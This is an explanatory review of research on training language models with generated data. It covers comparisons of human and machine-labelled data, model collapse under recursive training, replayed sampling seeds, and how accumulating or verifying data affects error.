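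They describe the human judgements as more nuanced, but some of their examples suggest the opposite. One pair sets "This place is not my #1 pick" against a sarcastic promise to return when in the mood for "being treated like crap". The human label marks the first as more negative, while GPT-3 chose the second, as many readers would. In another example, the question is whether Helen Keller ever read a novel by J. K. Rowling, and the reference answer is that Keller died before Rowling published one. GPT-4 preferred the response giving that reason, while the human label favours one claiming that Keller couldn't have read a novel because she was deaf and blind. Keller read Braille, so a model is no worse for failing to reproduce this label.

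### Preferences: degradation or mismatch?

The team then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on either the human or the LLM labels of each dataset. They call the trained models reward models, but each is a classifier that chooses between the first text, the second text and a tie. The table gives all eight accuracies.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | P2C | CoBBLEr |
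|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| LLM | Human | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| LLM | LLM | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Human | LLM | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The evidence for degraded performance is that models trained on LLM labels do worse than models trained on human labels when both are tested against human labels, by 15 points on P2C and 11 points on CoBBLEr. But the models trained on human labels do worse when both are tested against LLM labels, by 33 and 8 points, so the same reasoning would imply that human data degrades performance too.

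The table shows that a model predicts the kind of label it learned from better than the other kind. Das and colleagues say much the same when they discuss the experiment, writing that models trained on one set of preferences can't capture the other. They present this mismatch as a shortcoming of generated data only in their overall takeaways.

Developers usually collect preferences to learn what people want. If human labels define that goal, predicting them less well can still be called a deficit. This argument is fair when the labels record users' real wishes, but it is weaker for these datasets, where crowdworkers answered narrow questions and sometimes got them wrong. A more direct test would train an assistant on each set of labels and then ask people which assistant they prefer, as later studies of preference data do.

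Another problem with the P2C figures is that even the model trained and tested on human labels had little skill for generated labels to degrade. Its accuracy was 0.49, but its loss was 1.1, which is also what a model gets by giving each of the three labels equal probability (ln 3 ≈ 1.10). Uniform guessing has an accuracy of 0.33, and always choosing the most common label scores at least that much. The two models tested on the kind of label they weren't trained on scored 0.33 and 0.34, so they did no better than chance.

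The way Kim and colleagues built the dataset helps explain this. They picked only the first 1,000 pairs at random, and chose the other 4,000 because trained models disagreed about them. Two crowdworkers judged each pair, a third broke ties, and if all three differed the label became "no preference". A human "no preference" can therefore mean that the crowdworkers disagreed, whereas GPT-3's was a single answer. Kim and colleagues also derived a third set of labels from older annotation records. All three sets agreed on only 10.7% of the pairs, close to the roughly 11% expected if the labels were random.

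Kim and colleagues also used the labels as intended, to improve a sentiment classifier. Its accuracy was 69.0% without preferences, 71.5% with GPT-3's and 71.7% with the crowdworkers'. The last two differ by 0.2 points, much less than the spread between training runs, which was over a point. On pairs where the three sets of labels all differed, human labels were the most useful and GPT-3's the least. So GPT-3's labels were noisier, but using them instead of human labels barely changed the classifier's overall accuracy.

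The CoBBLEr result is easier to interpret because all four models clearly learned something, but the dataset has only 50 questions, and each answer appears in 14 pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether the data was split by question or by pair. If it was split by pair, a model could do well on the test by memorizing which answers had won in training.

### Free-form text: the classifier experiment

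The third part of the claim concerns text that a language model writes from an example. Das and colleagues took this data from *Is a prompt and a few samples all you need?* (Møller, Pera and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether generated examples can replace human ones in training classifiers. Møller and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT a human-written social media post with its label and asked for ten similar posts. In the task relevant here, the labels are "social dimensions" of conversation, such as support, conflict, fun, respect and power.

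The generated posts differ from the human ones in style. In the social dimensions data, Das and colleagues' classifiers labelled 91.1% of the generated texts formal, against 63.6% of the human ones, and found joy in 27.3% against 17.5%. They also read 110 pairs that differed in formality. In about half, only the generated text was fully punctuated. In one pair, the human post begins "Guysss" and begs for sponsorship for a climb, while the generated version is a tidy announcement of a charity bike ride. In other datasets, they compared how texts connect their parts, for instance by elaborating on a point or evaluating it. These connections varied more between reviews, debates and news in human writing than in generated writing.

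Das and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on either human or generated posts and tested both on human posts. The classifier trained on generated posts scored 0 to 0.2 lower in F1, depending on the label. They present this as a replication of Møller and colleagues, whose results were more mixed. In the earlier study, human data gave clearly better results on sentiment and on hate speech in Danish. On social dimensions, the task Das and colleagues chose, human data was only slightly better at 5,000 examples, and the generated sets with balanced labels had higher F1 at 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

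A deficit here could also have causes that aren't specific to machine-written text. Møller and colleagues generated 5,000 posts from just 500 human ones, so the generated set drew on far fewer original ideas than 5,000 human posts would. In the test set, only 13 of 1,497 posts had the label "power". If the starting posts had the same mix, about four of them had that label, and every generated example of power was a variation on those four. How much human data remains in the mix can matter a great deal. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) later found that replacing up to 90% of the human data with generated data reduced performance only slightly in fact verification and question answering, while replacing the last 10% caused severe declines.

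### Free-form text: do style differences explain the deficits?

Das and colleagues also tested whether the labels with the largest deficits were those with the largest differences in style. They chose the five attributes on which human and generated texts differed most. For each attribute, they measured how often the two texts in a pair differed within each label, and correlated this with the label's loss in F1. Four of the five correlations were significant: 0.75 for joy, 0.76 for neutral emotion, 0.80 for metaphor and 0.81 for sadness.

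These correlations are high, but the task has only nine labels, so each is calculated from about nine points. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.17 to 0.94. Some of the points are also unreliable. The test set has only 13 posts about power, so one more correct answer raises recall on that label by almost eight percentage points. Testing five attributes also makes it more likely that at least one correlation is due to chance, and a standard correction for this would leave only metaphor and sadness near the threshold for significance. The four results are not independent either, because joy, neutral and sadness all come from the same emotion classifier.

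In the appendix's figures for this dataset, the five largest differences are in formality, joy, neutral emotion, metaphor and sadness. The attribute without a significant correlation was therefore probably formality, which has by far the largest difference, though the selection of attributes hides this. Formality may have differed so much for every label that it couldn't distinguish between them. Still, if differences in style caused the deficits, one would expect the largest difference to show some correlation with them.

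The rarity of some labels could also explain the whole pattern. When a label has few starting posts, the generator has little to work from, so the generated posts may both stray further from human style and make poorer training data. Style differences and performance loss would then increase together without one causing the other. Das and colleagues write only that style differences "may be associated with" worse performance, and they call for a larger, systematic study.

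### What the study can support

The paper gives stronger evidence that generated data differed from human data in 2023 than that the differences made models worse. For instructions, which data gives better results depends on the test. For preferences, the results show only that human and generated labels disagree. The classifier trained on generated data did do worse on human test posts, but this was a single task, and the generated data was based on far fewer human originals. None of the three comparisons isolates an artefact as the cause. Das and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and acknowledge that the human data may be unrepresentative and that they didn't vary the size of the training sets or use the latest prompting methods.

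The models are also old. GPT-3, ChatGPT and early versions of GPT-4 generated the data, and the models trained on it were RoBERTa and Llama 2. An answer like "(a)" to a question about neighbouring countries reflects a weak generator, and error rates from that period are a poor guide to data generated in 2026. Differences in style may last longer, because a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily write more like a person on social media.

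## What happens when each model learns only from the last one's output?

Das and colleagues trained each model once, on data from generators that had learned mostly from human text. Replacement is the strictest form of recursive training. Researchers sample from the current model, train a new one on that sample alone, and repeat the process with the new model. Only the first model learns from human text, so anything that one model fails to learn, or happens not to generate, is missing from the next model's data.

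Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute the decline to three kinds of error. The main one arises because a finite sample never exactly matches the distribution it came from. Another comes from limited model capacity. For example, a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks, however much data there is. In that case, limited capacity alone adds error only in the first generation, because each later bell curve can match the previous one exactly. The third comes from imperfect training, which may miss the best fit even when the model could represent it. These errors can also make each other worse. If a model wrongly gives some probability to nonsense, it will generate some, and the next model will train on it.

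### How a rare event disappears

Suppose the "model" is just a table of how often each outcome occurred, so sampling is the only source of error. One outcome starts with a probability of 0.01, and each generation builds a new table from 100 draws. The probability that this outcome is missing from the first 100 draws is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If it is missing, the new table gives it a probability of zero, and it can never reappear. If it is present, its frequency may still be too high or too low, and the next generation draws from that wrong frequency. The probability that it is gone after two generations is about 0.53. Eventually only one outcome survives, and the probability that it is this one is 0.01.

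With 1,000 samples per generation, the chance of losing the same event in one round falls to about 1 in 23,000. But even in a larger sample, things that are rare relative to its size can still disappear. Something that occurs once in a billion examples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next billion. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of generations before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

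Complete collapse, where only one outcome is left, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution (a measure of how spread out it is). Since there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. When there are many possible outcomes, their formula overstates the time to collapse. Population geneticists know the same process as the Wright–Fisher model, and its expected duration is at most about twice the sample size. For a quadrillion tokens, that is still an enormous number of generations, but it is a poor guide to how soon rare items are lost, because they start to disappear in the first generation.

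Yarin Gal, a co-author of the Nature paper, told Communications of the ACM that events the model fails to sample "will never appear again". This is exactly true of the table but only roughly true of a language model, which gives every token some probability and so can produce a word missing from its latest training data.

### How a bell curve narrows

Now suppose the model is a Gaussian, a bell curve described by its mean and variance, and each generation fits a new one to 100 samples by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too short, and the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. After n generations, the expected share of the original variance is

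(1 − 1/100)^n

which is about 37% after 100 generations.

Meanwhile the mean drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that the fitted variance falls short, on average, by exactly the variance of the estimated mean. If someone ran this chain many times, the hundredth curve from each run would be narrower than the original, but the curves would be centred in different places, and pooled together they would have the original spread.

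The standard correction for the 1% bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100 when averaging the squared distances. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its average would be 1, but one rise and one fall together would leave 75% of the variance. With 100 samples, the factors are much closer to 1. The typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000, while a few chains with enormous variance keep the average constant.

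The same reasoning makes the maximum-likelihood figure of 37% look too optimistic. It is an average, and the typical chain keeps only about 13%.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small model that Meta released in 2022, and wikitext2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. The team then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset for five epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated the process through generation 9. They ran the experiment five times.

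They report that training on generated data raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues, who studied the curves in the 2023 preprint, describe perplexity rising at first, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. With a starting perplexity of 34, the plateau would be about 38 to 51. The two accounts are compatible if the 20-to-28-point increase refers to the peak.

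In a second variant, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the team found only minor degradation. The plot for this variant ends at a perplexity of 42, while the plot for the other goes up to 60. But the models in the second variant trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the human data may not explain the whole difference.

The sample outputs show more than the perplexities do. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To check whether repetition was the cause, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases during generation. This made later models worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

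The set-up is harsher than most real training. In the paper's notation, the next dataset comes from a mixture

p_next = α · p_new model + β · p_previous data + γ · p_original data

and the theory sets β and γ to zero. The article at first printed α and γ as zero, which would have left out the new model's output, and an *Author Correction* (2025) fixed this. Nobody in the main experiment adds human text or discards bad continuations, and each generator is no more capable than its student. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. That alone narrows the text, whereas the theory assumes fair samples.

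In other respects the experiment is mild, because each fine-tuning run starts from a pretrained model that keeps much of what it learned from human text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that training every generation from scratch could be worse, but they judged it too expensive to test. Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse requires several steps, each depending on the output of the last, and that it isn't the imminent disaster described in some news coverage.

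### Later experiments

A similar decline has appeared in other small models. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning of a 125-million-parameter GPT model on WikiText-103, a larger Wikipedia corpus. Without real data, the number of distinct word sequences fell almost to zero and test perplexity got steadily worse. Adding a modest amount of real data kept training stable.

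Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used much larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them. They repeated each condition five times. Their idea comes from experiments in which each person learns an artificial language from the previous learner. The language gets more regular as learners simplify it, but it becomes useless if nobody needs it to communicate.

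To test this in language models, they measured the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in structure. For instance, "Mary gave a book to John" is similar in both respects to a sentence in which a teacher gives a prize to a student. Without filtering, the correlation rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Starting from artificial, perfectly regular text produced a similar pattern, from 0.52 to 0.54 and then down to 0.33. This suggests that the removal of noise from messy human text may not fully explain the early rise, although the rise with artificial text was very small. Someone who ran only three generations might have concluded that recursive training improves language.

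In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues studied continual pretraining, in which an already pretrained model trains on more documents with the same loss. This is closer to how generated web text would reach a model than fine-tuning on a few Wikipedia articles. Because earlier studies had used different tools and measures of collapse, they built collapsebench, a framework that automates the loop of selecting data, training and generating. When the share of generated text was high, accuracy dropped consistently over the iterations, and realistic curation reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. A fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of degradation than a rise in perplexity, which might only mean that the model's style has moved away from that of the test text. The result doesn't extend to training data with a low share of generated text.

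### Replayed sampling noise

Some of the fastest collapses may come from a setting in the software that generates the text. Researchers often fix the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program draws, so that others can repeat their runs. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a fixed seed can make the text produced in recursive training lose its variety within three generations.

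To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. With fresh draws, every token comes up exactly as often as its probability says. But if a researcher gives one seed to a whole batch of prompts, all of them get the same draws at the same step. A token with probability p and draw x then wins in a share of the prompts equal to

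e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

The draws average 1, but some are tiny. If a token has a probability of 0.1 in many different prompts and its draw is 0.01, it is chosen in about 91% of them. The next model trains on this text and learns to give the token a higher probability. If the next generation reuses the seed, the token gets the same draw, and at a probability of 0.2 it would be chosen in 96% of the prompts.

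Liu and Han tested this with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. For two of the models, they also varied whether the batch shared a seed and whether every generation reused it, and tried all four combinations. The table gives the share after generation 3.

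| Same seed for the whole batch | Same seeds in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and reuse caused the fast loss. Across seven models from five families, this combination reduced the share to between 0.045 and 0.38, while independent seeds kept it at 0.98 or higher.

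Some of the damage remains in the model even when it is sampled with independent seeds. In StableLM-2-1.6B, one phrase ended up in every sample. When Liu and Han ran the third-generation model with independent seeds, variety recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of samples. Using a new shared seed in each generation can also lead to repeated phrases over longer chains. By generation 8, one phrase had reached 15% of samples in StableLM-3B, and another had reached 30% in Minitron-4B.

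Recursive training was still harmful with independent seeds. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, rose by between a third and about 100% in three generations. The other three became incoherent. By generation 3, 93% of the samples from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols, but its share of distinct sequences stayed near 1 because the nonsense differed from sample to sample.

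These results cast doubt on earlier reports of fast collapse, though it isn't clear how many. Liu and Han examined one published pipeline, from *Collapse or Thrive*, a study of different ways to combine real and generated data. The pipeline's script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed. In one round of the data released for Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much this repetition affected the study's results. Replayed noise is unlikely to explain Shumailov and colleagues' results, because ordinary beam search makes no random draws. Liu and Han ran only one chain for most of their conditions, and the fast loss did not appear at a lower sampling temperature of 0.7.

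### Looking for early signs

If rare material disappears first, average scores may look fine while a model is already deteriorating. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for warning signs in the entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of texts. Low entropy means the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

Zhang first ran five recursive chains on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. Zhang counted a warning when entropy fell below half its starting value, and a visible collapse when perplexity rose above five times its best value and never recovered. The warning came before the collapse in all five chains, at a median of generation 4 compared with generation 6.

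Zhang then repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on WikiText-2.

| Generation | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

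Without real data, perplexity improves for two generations while entropy falls, which supports the claim that a good average can hide a problem. But the warning rule works less well here than on TinyStories. Entropy first drops below half its starting value at generation 4, when perplexity has already more than doubled from its best. The warning comes before the collapse only because the threshold for collapse is so high. The chain with 10% real data also triggers the warning, at generation 2, but never collapses. Falling entropy therefore seems to be a reason to look more closely, but only weak evidence of collapse by itself.

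In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of spread that requires only a model's outputs. They turn each output into a vector, stack the vectors in a matrix M, and track the logarithm of the determinant of MMᵀ. If the model starts giving nearly the same reply to different prompts, the vectors point in fewer directions and this number falls sharply. They also derive bounds that let a developer estimate it from a fraction of the outputs. The measure can still miss a model like Granite, whose outputs differ from one another but make no sense, so it would also need a quality check.

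### Which of these models collapsed?

Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as losing information about the tails of the distribution (rare data), and late collapse as converging to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variance. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the results that follow are based on various other definitions. Here are the eight definitions they found in the literature, with the cases above that seem to meet each one.

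| Definition of collapse | Cases that meet it |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in loss on real data | Arguably Zhang's GPT-2 without real data; papers often set no threshold |
| Any rise in that loss | OPT-125m; Zhang's GPT-2 without real data |
| Loss that grows without bound | The Gaussian with the corrected variance, on average |
| Variance or diversity shrinking towards zero | The Gaussian; nearly, the GPT model on WikiText-103 and StableLM with replayed seeds |
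| A change in how loss improves with more data | None; the experiments weren't designed to test it |
| Distinct groups in the data vanish or merge | The frequency table, eventually |
| Rare real data disappear | The frequency table and the Gaussian; rare word forms and constructions in Guo and colleagues' models |
| Output appears that real data would never contain | OPT-125m; Liu and Han's incoherent models |

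In the Gaussian case, two definitions of collapse are easy to confuse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the original distribution and its latest copy grows without limit, and that the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. The distance grows without limit only on average. In a typical chain, the mean moves less and less as the variance shrinks, and eventually settles, but a few chains whose means drift extremely far raise the average.

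Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the OPT-125m result counts as model collapse only because later models produced text the first would never have produced. They see no unbounded loss, merged groups or lost tails. They are right about unbounded loss, since perplexity levelled off, but they seem to rule out lost tails too quickly. Later models also produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as would happen if rare material were being lost, and average perplexity can't show whether it was. The result also meets another definition on their list, which counts any rise in loss as collapse.

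Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define "collapse" differently. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) recursively trained a generator of face images. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) used the word only for errors that keep growing, and cited the same curve as evidence that adding new data to old avoids collapse.

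Schaeffer and colleagues' larger objection is to the assumption that each model's output replaces the earlier training data. Developers don't discard existing web data after training a model, so Schaeffer and colleagues give little weight to experiments that make this assumption when forecasting the future of pretraining. This is a fair objection to predictions that AI text on the web will ruin the next generation of models. It has less force for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own latest answers, which is much closer to what these experiments did. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect future models to lose some rare data, even if average loss never rises catastrophically, but they leave open how much will be lost and how fast.

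## Does keeping human data or selecting outputs prevent collapse?

In the chains described so far, researchers mostly discarded each generation's training data before training the next model. Developers who keep their old data and add to it, or who check generated text before using it, are in a different situation.

### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing earlier data with accumulating it. Its theory covers linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates new labels for the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and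 the true, noise-free values.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already worked out the error under replacement after n generations:

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Every generation adds as much error as the first. Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved, the error is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the fitted weights 1/i as far as the first batch's and adds 1/i² as much squared error. These contributions never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if each batch replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the batches accumulate.

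The old data have to stay in the training set, because a larger dataset alone only slows the growth of the error. If the i-th model trains on i × T examples that all come from its immediate predecessor, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations, n. This is slower than under ordinary replacement, but the error still has no upper limit.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. It also assumes uncorrelated features, more examples than features, and batches of equal size. It covers average error and doesn't directly address rare cases, but accumulation can help with those too. A rare outcome that appears in the first human sample stays in the data, although its share can drift. If that sample misses the outcome, accumulation can't recover it.

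Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models on TinyStories, starting from scratch in each generation. Every model generated as much text as the original dataset contained. The table gives the validation loss.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 4, replacement with a growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
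| Same, on a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

Accumulation prevented the rise in loss in every case, and loss even fell. The later models also trained for longer, so the fall doesn't mean that the generated stories were as good as the originals. On a fifth of the data, adding three generated batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but going through the original stories three times lowered it further, to 1.99.

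TinyStories is machine-written, so the experiment used no human data. It shows whether models drift from the data they started with, regardless of its source.

The results were less clear for a model that generates images of faces. Its error rose even under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model had not lost the ability to represent glasses, since it could still reconstruct them when given a photo that contained them.

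### Drawing a fixed amount from a growing pool

Accumulating data makes each training run larger than the last. A developer with a fixed budget has to train on a sample of the accumulated data instead. If each generation adds as much generated text as there was human text at the start, only 10% of the sample is human-written by the tenth generation.

In *Collapse or Thrive* (ICML 2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this rule on Gaussians, on another simple way of estimating a distribution, and on fine-tuned language models. Performance on real data worsened gradually under this rule, whereas it collapsed under replacement and stayed stable under full accumulation. Liu and Han found replayed noise in the study's pipeline, which makes the language-model results less certain than the others.

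The table shows the calculated effect of a fixed budget on a model that only estimates an average. It gives the expected squared error as a multiple of its value after the first fit, assuming large batches.

| Rule | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replacement with a growing dataset | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| Fixed-size sample from the pool | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
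| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

With a fixed training budget, each model trains on only part of the pool, which adds sampling noise and reduces accuracy. The error still levels off in this simple case because each new batch has less influence as the pool grows. It is harder to tell from a few generations of training whether the slow decline in language models would also level off.

### Strong model collapse

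The most serious objection to this optimism comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also study linear regression, but they ask what happens as the dataset grows while a constant share of it is generated. With N examples in total and a generated share p, the error is roughly

error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

where c² is the average squared gap between the generator's noise-free labels and the true ones. More data shrink the first term but leave the second untouched. The reason is that a model trained on a mixture ends up with weights between the true ones and the generator's. It is off by p times the generator's own mistake, and squaring that gives p²c².

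Any constant share of flawed data eventually stops the error from falling. Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example in the preprint's abstract and one in a thousand in the published version. But this error floor shrinks with the square of the share. Suppose there are 100 features and both σ² and c² are 1. With a generated share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, which starts to matter at around 10,000 examples. With a share of 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and it takes about a million examples to get near it. At one in a thousand, the floor is a millionth of the generator's own error.

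Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks that classify handwritten digits, where the error stopped improving unless the generated share was close to zero. Their evidence from language models is weaker. They trained GPT-2 on a mix of stories from another GPT-2 and "real" stories from BabiStories, a recreation of TinyStories that was itself written by the open model Mixtral. With moderate amounts of GPT-2 text in the mix, adding data improved the model more slowly. They expected this improvement to plateau eventually but did not observe it.

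The two theories agree when we put numbers into them. For example, we can use 100 features, σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples per generation in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula.

| Training data | Examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only, first generation | 1,000 | 0.111 |
| Accumulation, tenth generation | 10,000 | 0.172 |
| Real data only | 10,000 | 0.010 |

Error stays bounded when data accumulates, so the model avoids collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it. But ten times as much data brought no improvement, and the model is 17 times worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. This counts as collapse under Dohmatob and colleagues' definition, which is also on Schaeffer and colleagues' list. The two definitions are easy to confuse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) define collapse as degradation over successive generations,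 but soon afterward write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse.

Two features of the theorem limit what it implies for generated data. It assumes that c² stays constant as the dataset grows, so it doesn't apply to a generator that keeps getting more accurate. It also treats data as synthetic whenever its distribution differs from that of the test data. The result therefore covers mismatched data in general, including forum posts written by people when the model's job is to write news reports.

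The same formula also shows when mismatched data help. With 1,000 real examples, the error is 0.111. Adding 1,000 generated ones with c² = 0.1 lowers it to 0.079, because the reduction in noise outweighs the generator's mistakes. With 100,000 real examples, the error is 0.001, and adding 100,000 generated ones raises it to 0.026. Dohmatob and colleagues show that when real data are plentiful, the best weight for the generated examples approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them.

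### Why selection can add information

The discussion so far has assumed that developers train on generated data without checking it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when someone checks the data first. The researchers trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that summarise what a matrix does). Its default answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the test matrices. When the researchers kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them. But the model could not pick out these good answers, as the candidate it rated most probable was within 1% for only 19.2% of matrices.

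A program that calculates a matrix's eigenvalues can identify which of the generator's answers are correct. It uses the matrix itself rather than what the generator has learned, so the selected examples carry information that the generator lacks. Unit tests can do the same for code.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Let e be the share of generated labels that are wrong, and suppose the verifier keeps a correct label with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. After selection, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if

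(1 − e)a > eb

which is the same as e < 1 / (1 + b/a). For tasks with two possible labels, Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a student trained on the selection is perfectly accurate below this threshold and always wrong above it. If a generator is wrong 70% of the time, a verifier that keeps every correct label and 40% of the wrong ones is good enough, because the threshold is 0.71. If it lets through half of the wrong ones, the threshold drops to 0.67 and training fails. Without any selection, the threshold is 0.5.

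The change is less abrupt in real tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, a student trained on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator had seen, did worse than the generator. With perfect checking, accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier that let through roughly half of the wrong answers was enough to beat the generator, although under the theorem a generator with an 80% error rate would need a stricter one. This is probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels every mistake on an example is the same.

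Judging prose is harder. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a large set of news articles paired with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected from its summaries in three ways and trained new models on each selection.

- **By overlap with the human summaries:** training on the best eighth gave a higher ROUGE-1 score than training on all the human summaries.
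- **By the generator's own confidence:** the new model did better than the generator.
- **By the confidence of a fine-tuned Llama 3:** the new model did about as well as with random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries by the same measure.

The first result is weak evidence that generated summaries can beat human ones, because the team used ROUGE both to select the summaries and to score the models. The method also requires a human summary of every article, so people still have to write them. Feng and colleagues attribute the second result to the generator's tendency to pick examples that are easy to learn and to the new information in the additional articles. The third result suggests that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier, because a verifier's usefulness depends on whether it can tell this particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones.

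Feng and colleagues use "collapse" for any case where a student model does worse than its generator, and they tested only one round of training. Over many rounds, the verifier's mistakes matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a 2025 paper on repeated retraining, finds that verified data improve a linear model at first but eventually pull it towards whatever the verifier counts as correct. Unless the verifier is perfect, the early gains can stop or reverse.

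### When people choose what they like

Much of the selection on the web reflects taste, because people ask a model for several pictures or drafts and post their favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that if each new model trains on such choices, the outputs move towards what the people choosing like most. The outputs can seem to improve steadily while their variety disappears.

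For example, suppose a model writes half of its poems in rhyme and half in free verse. Users see two poems at a time and post one. When the two differ in form, 60% of users choose the rhyming one. If s is the share of rhyming poems, the share among the posted poems is

s + 0.2 × s(1 − s)

The next model learns this new share, and the process repeats. Rhyme rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Free verse almost vanishes, although 40% of users prefer it. A larger sample would not prevent this, because the calculation involves no sampling error.

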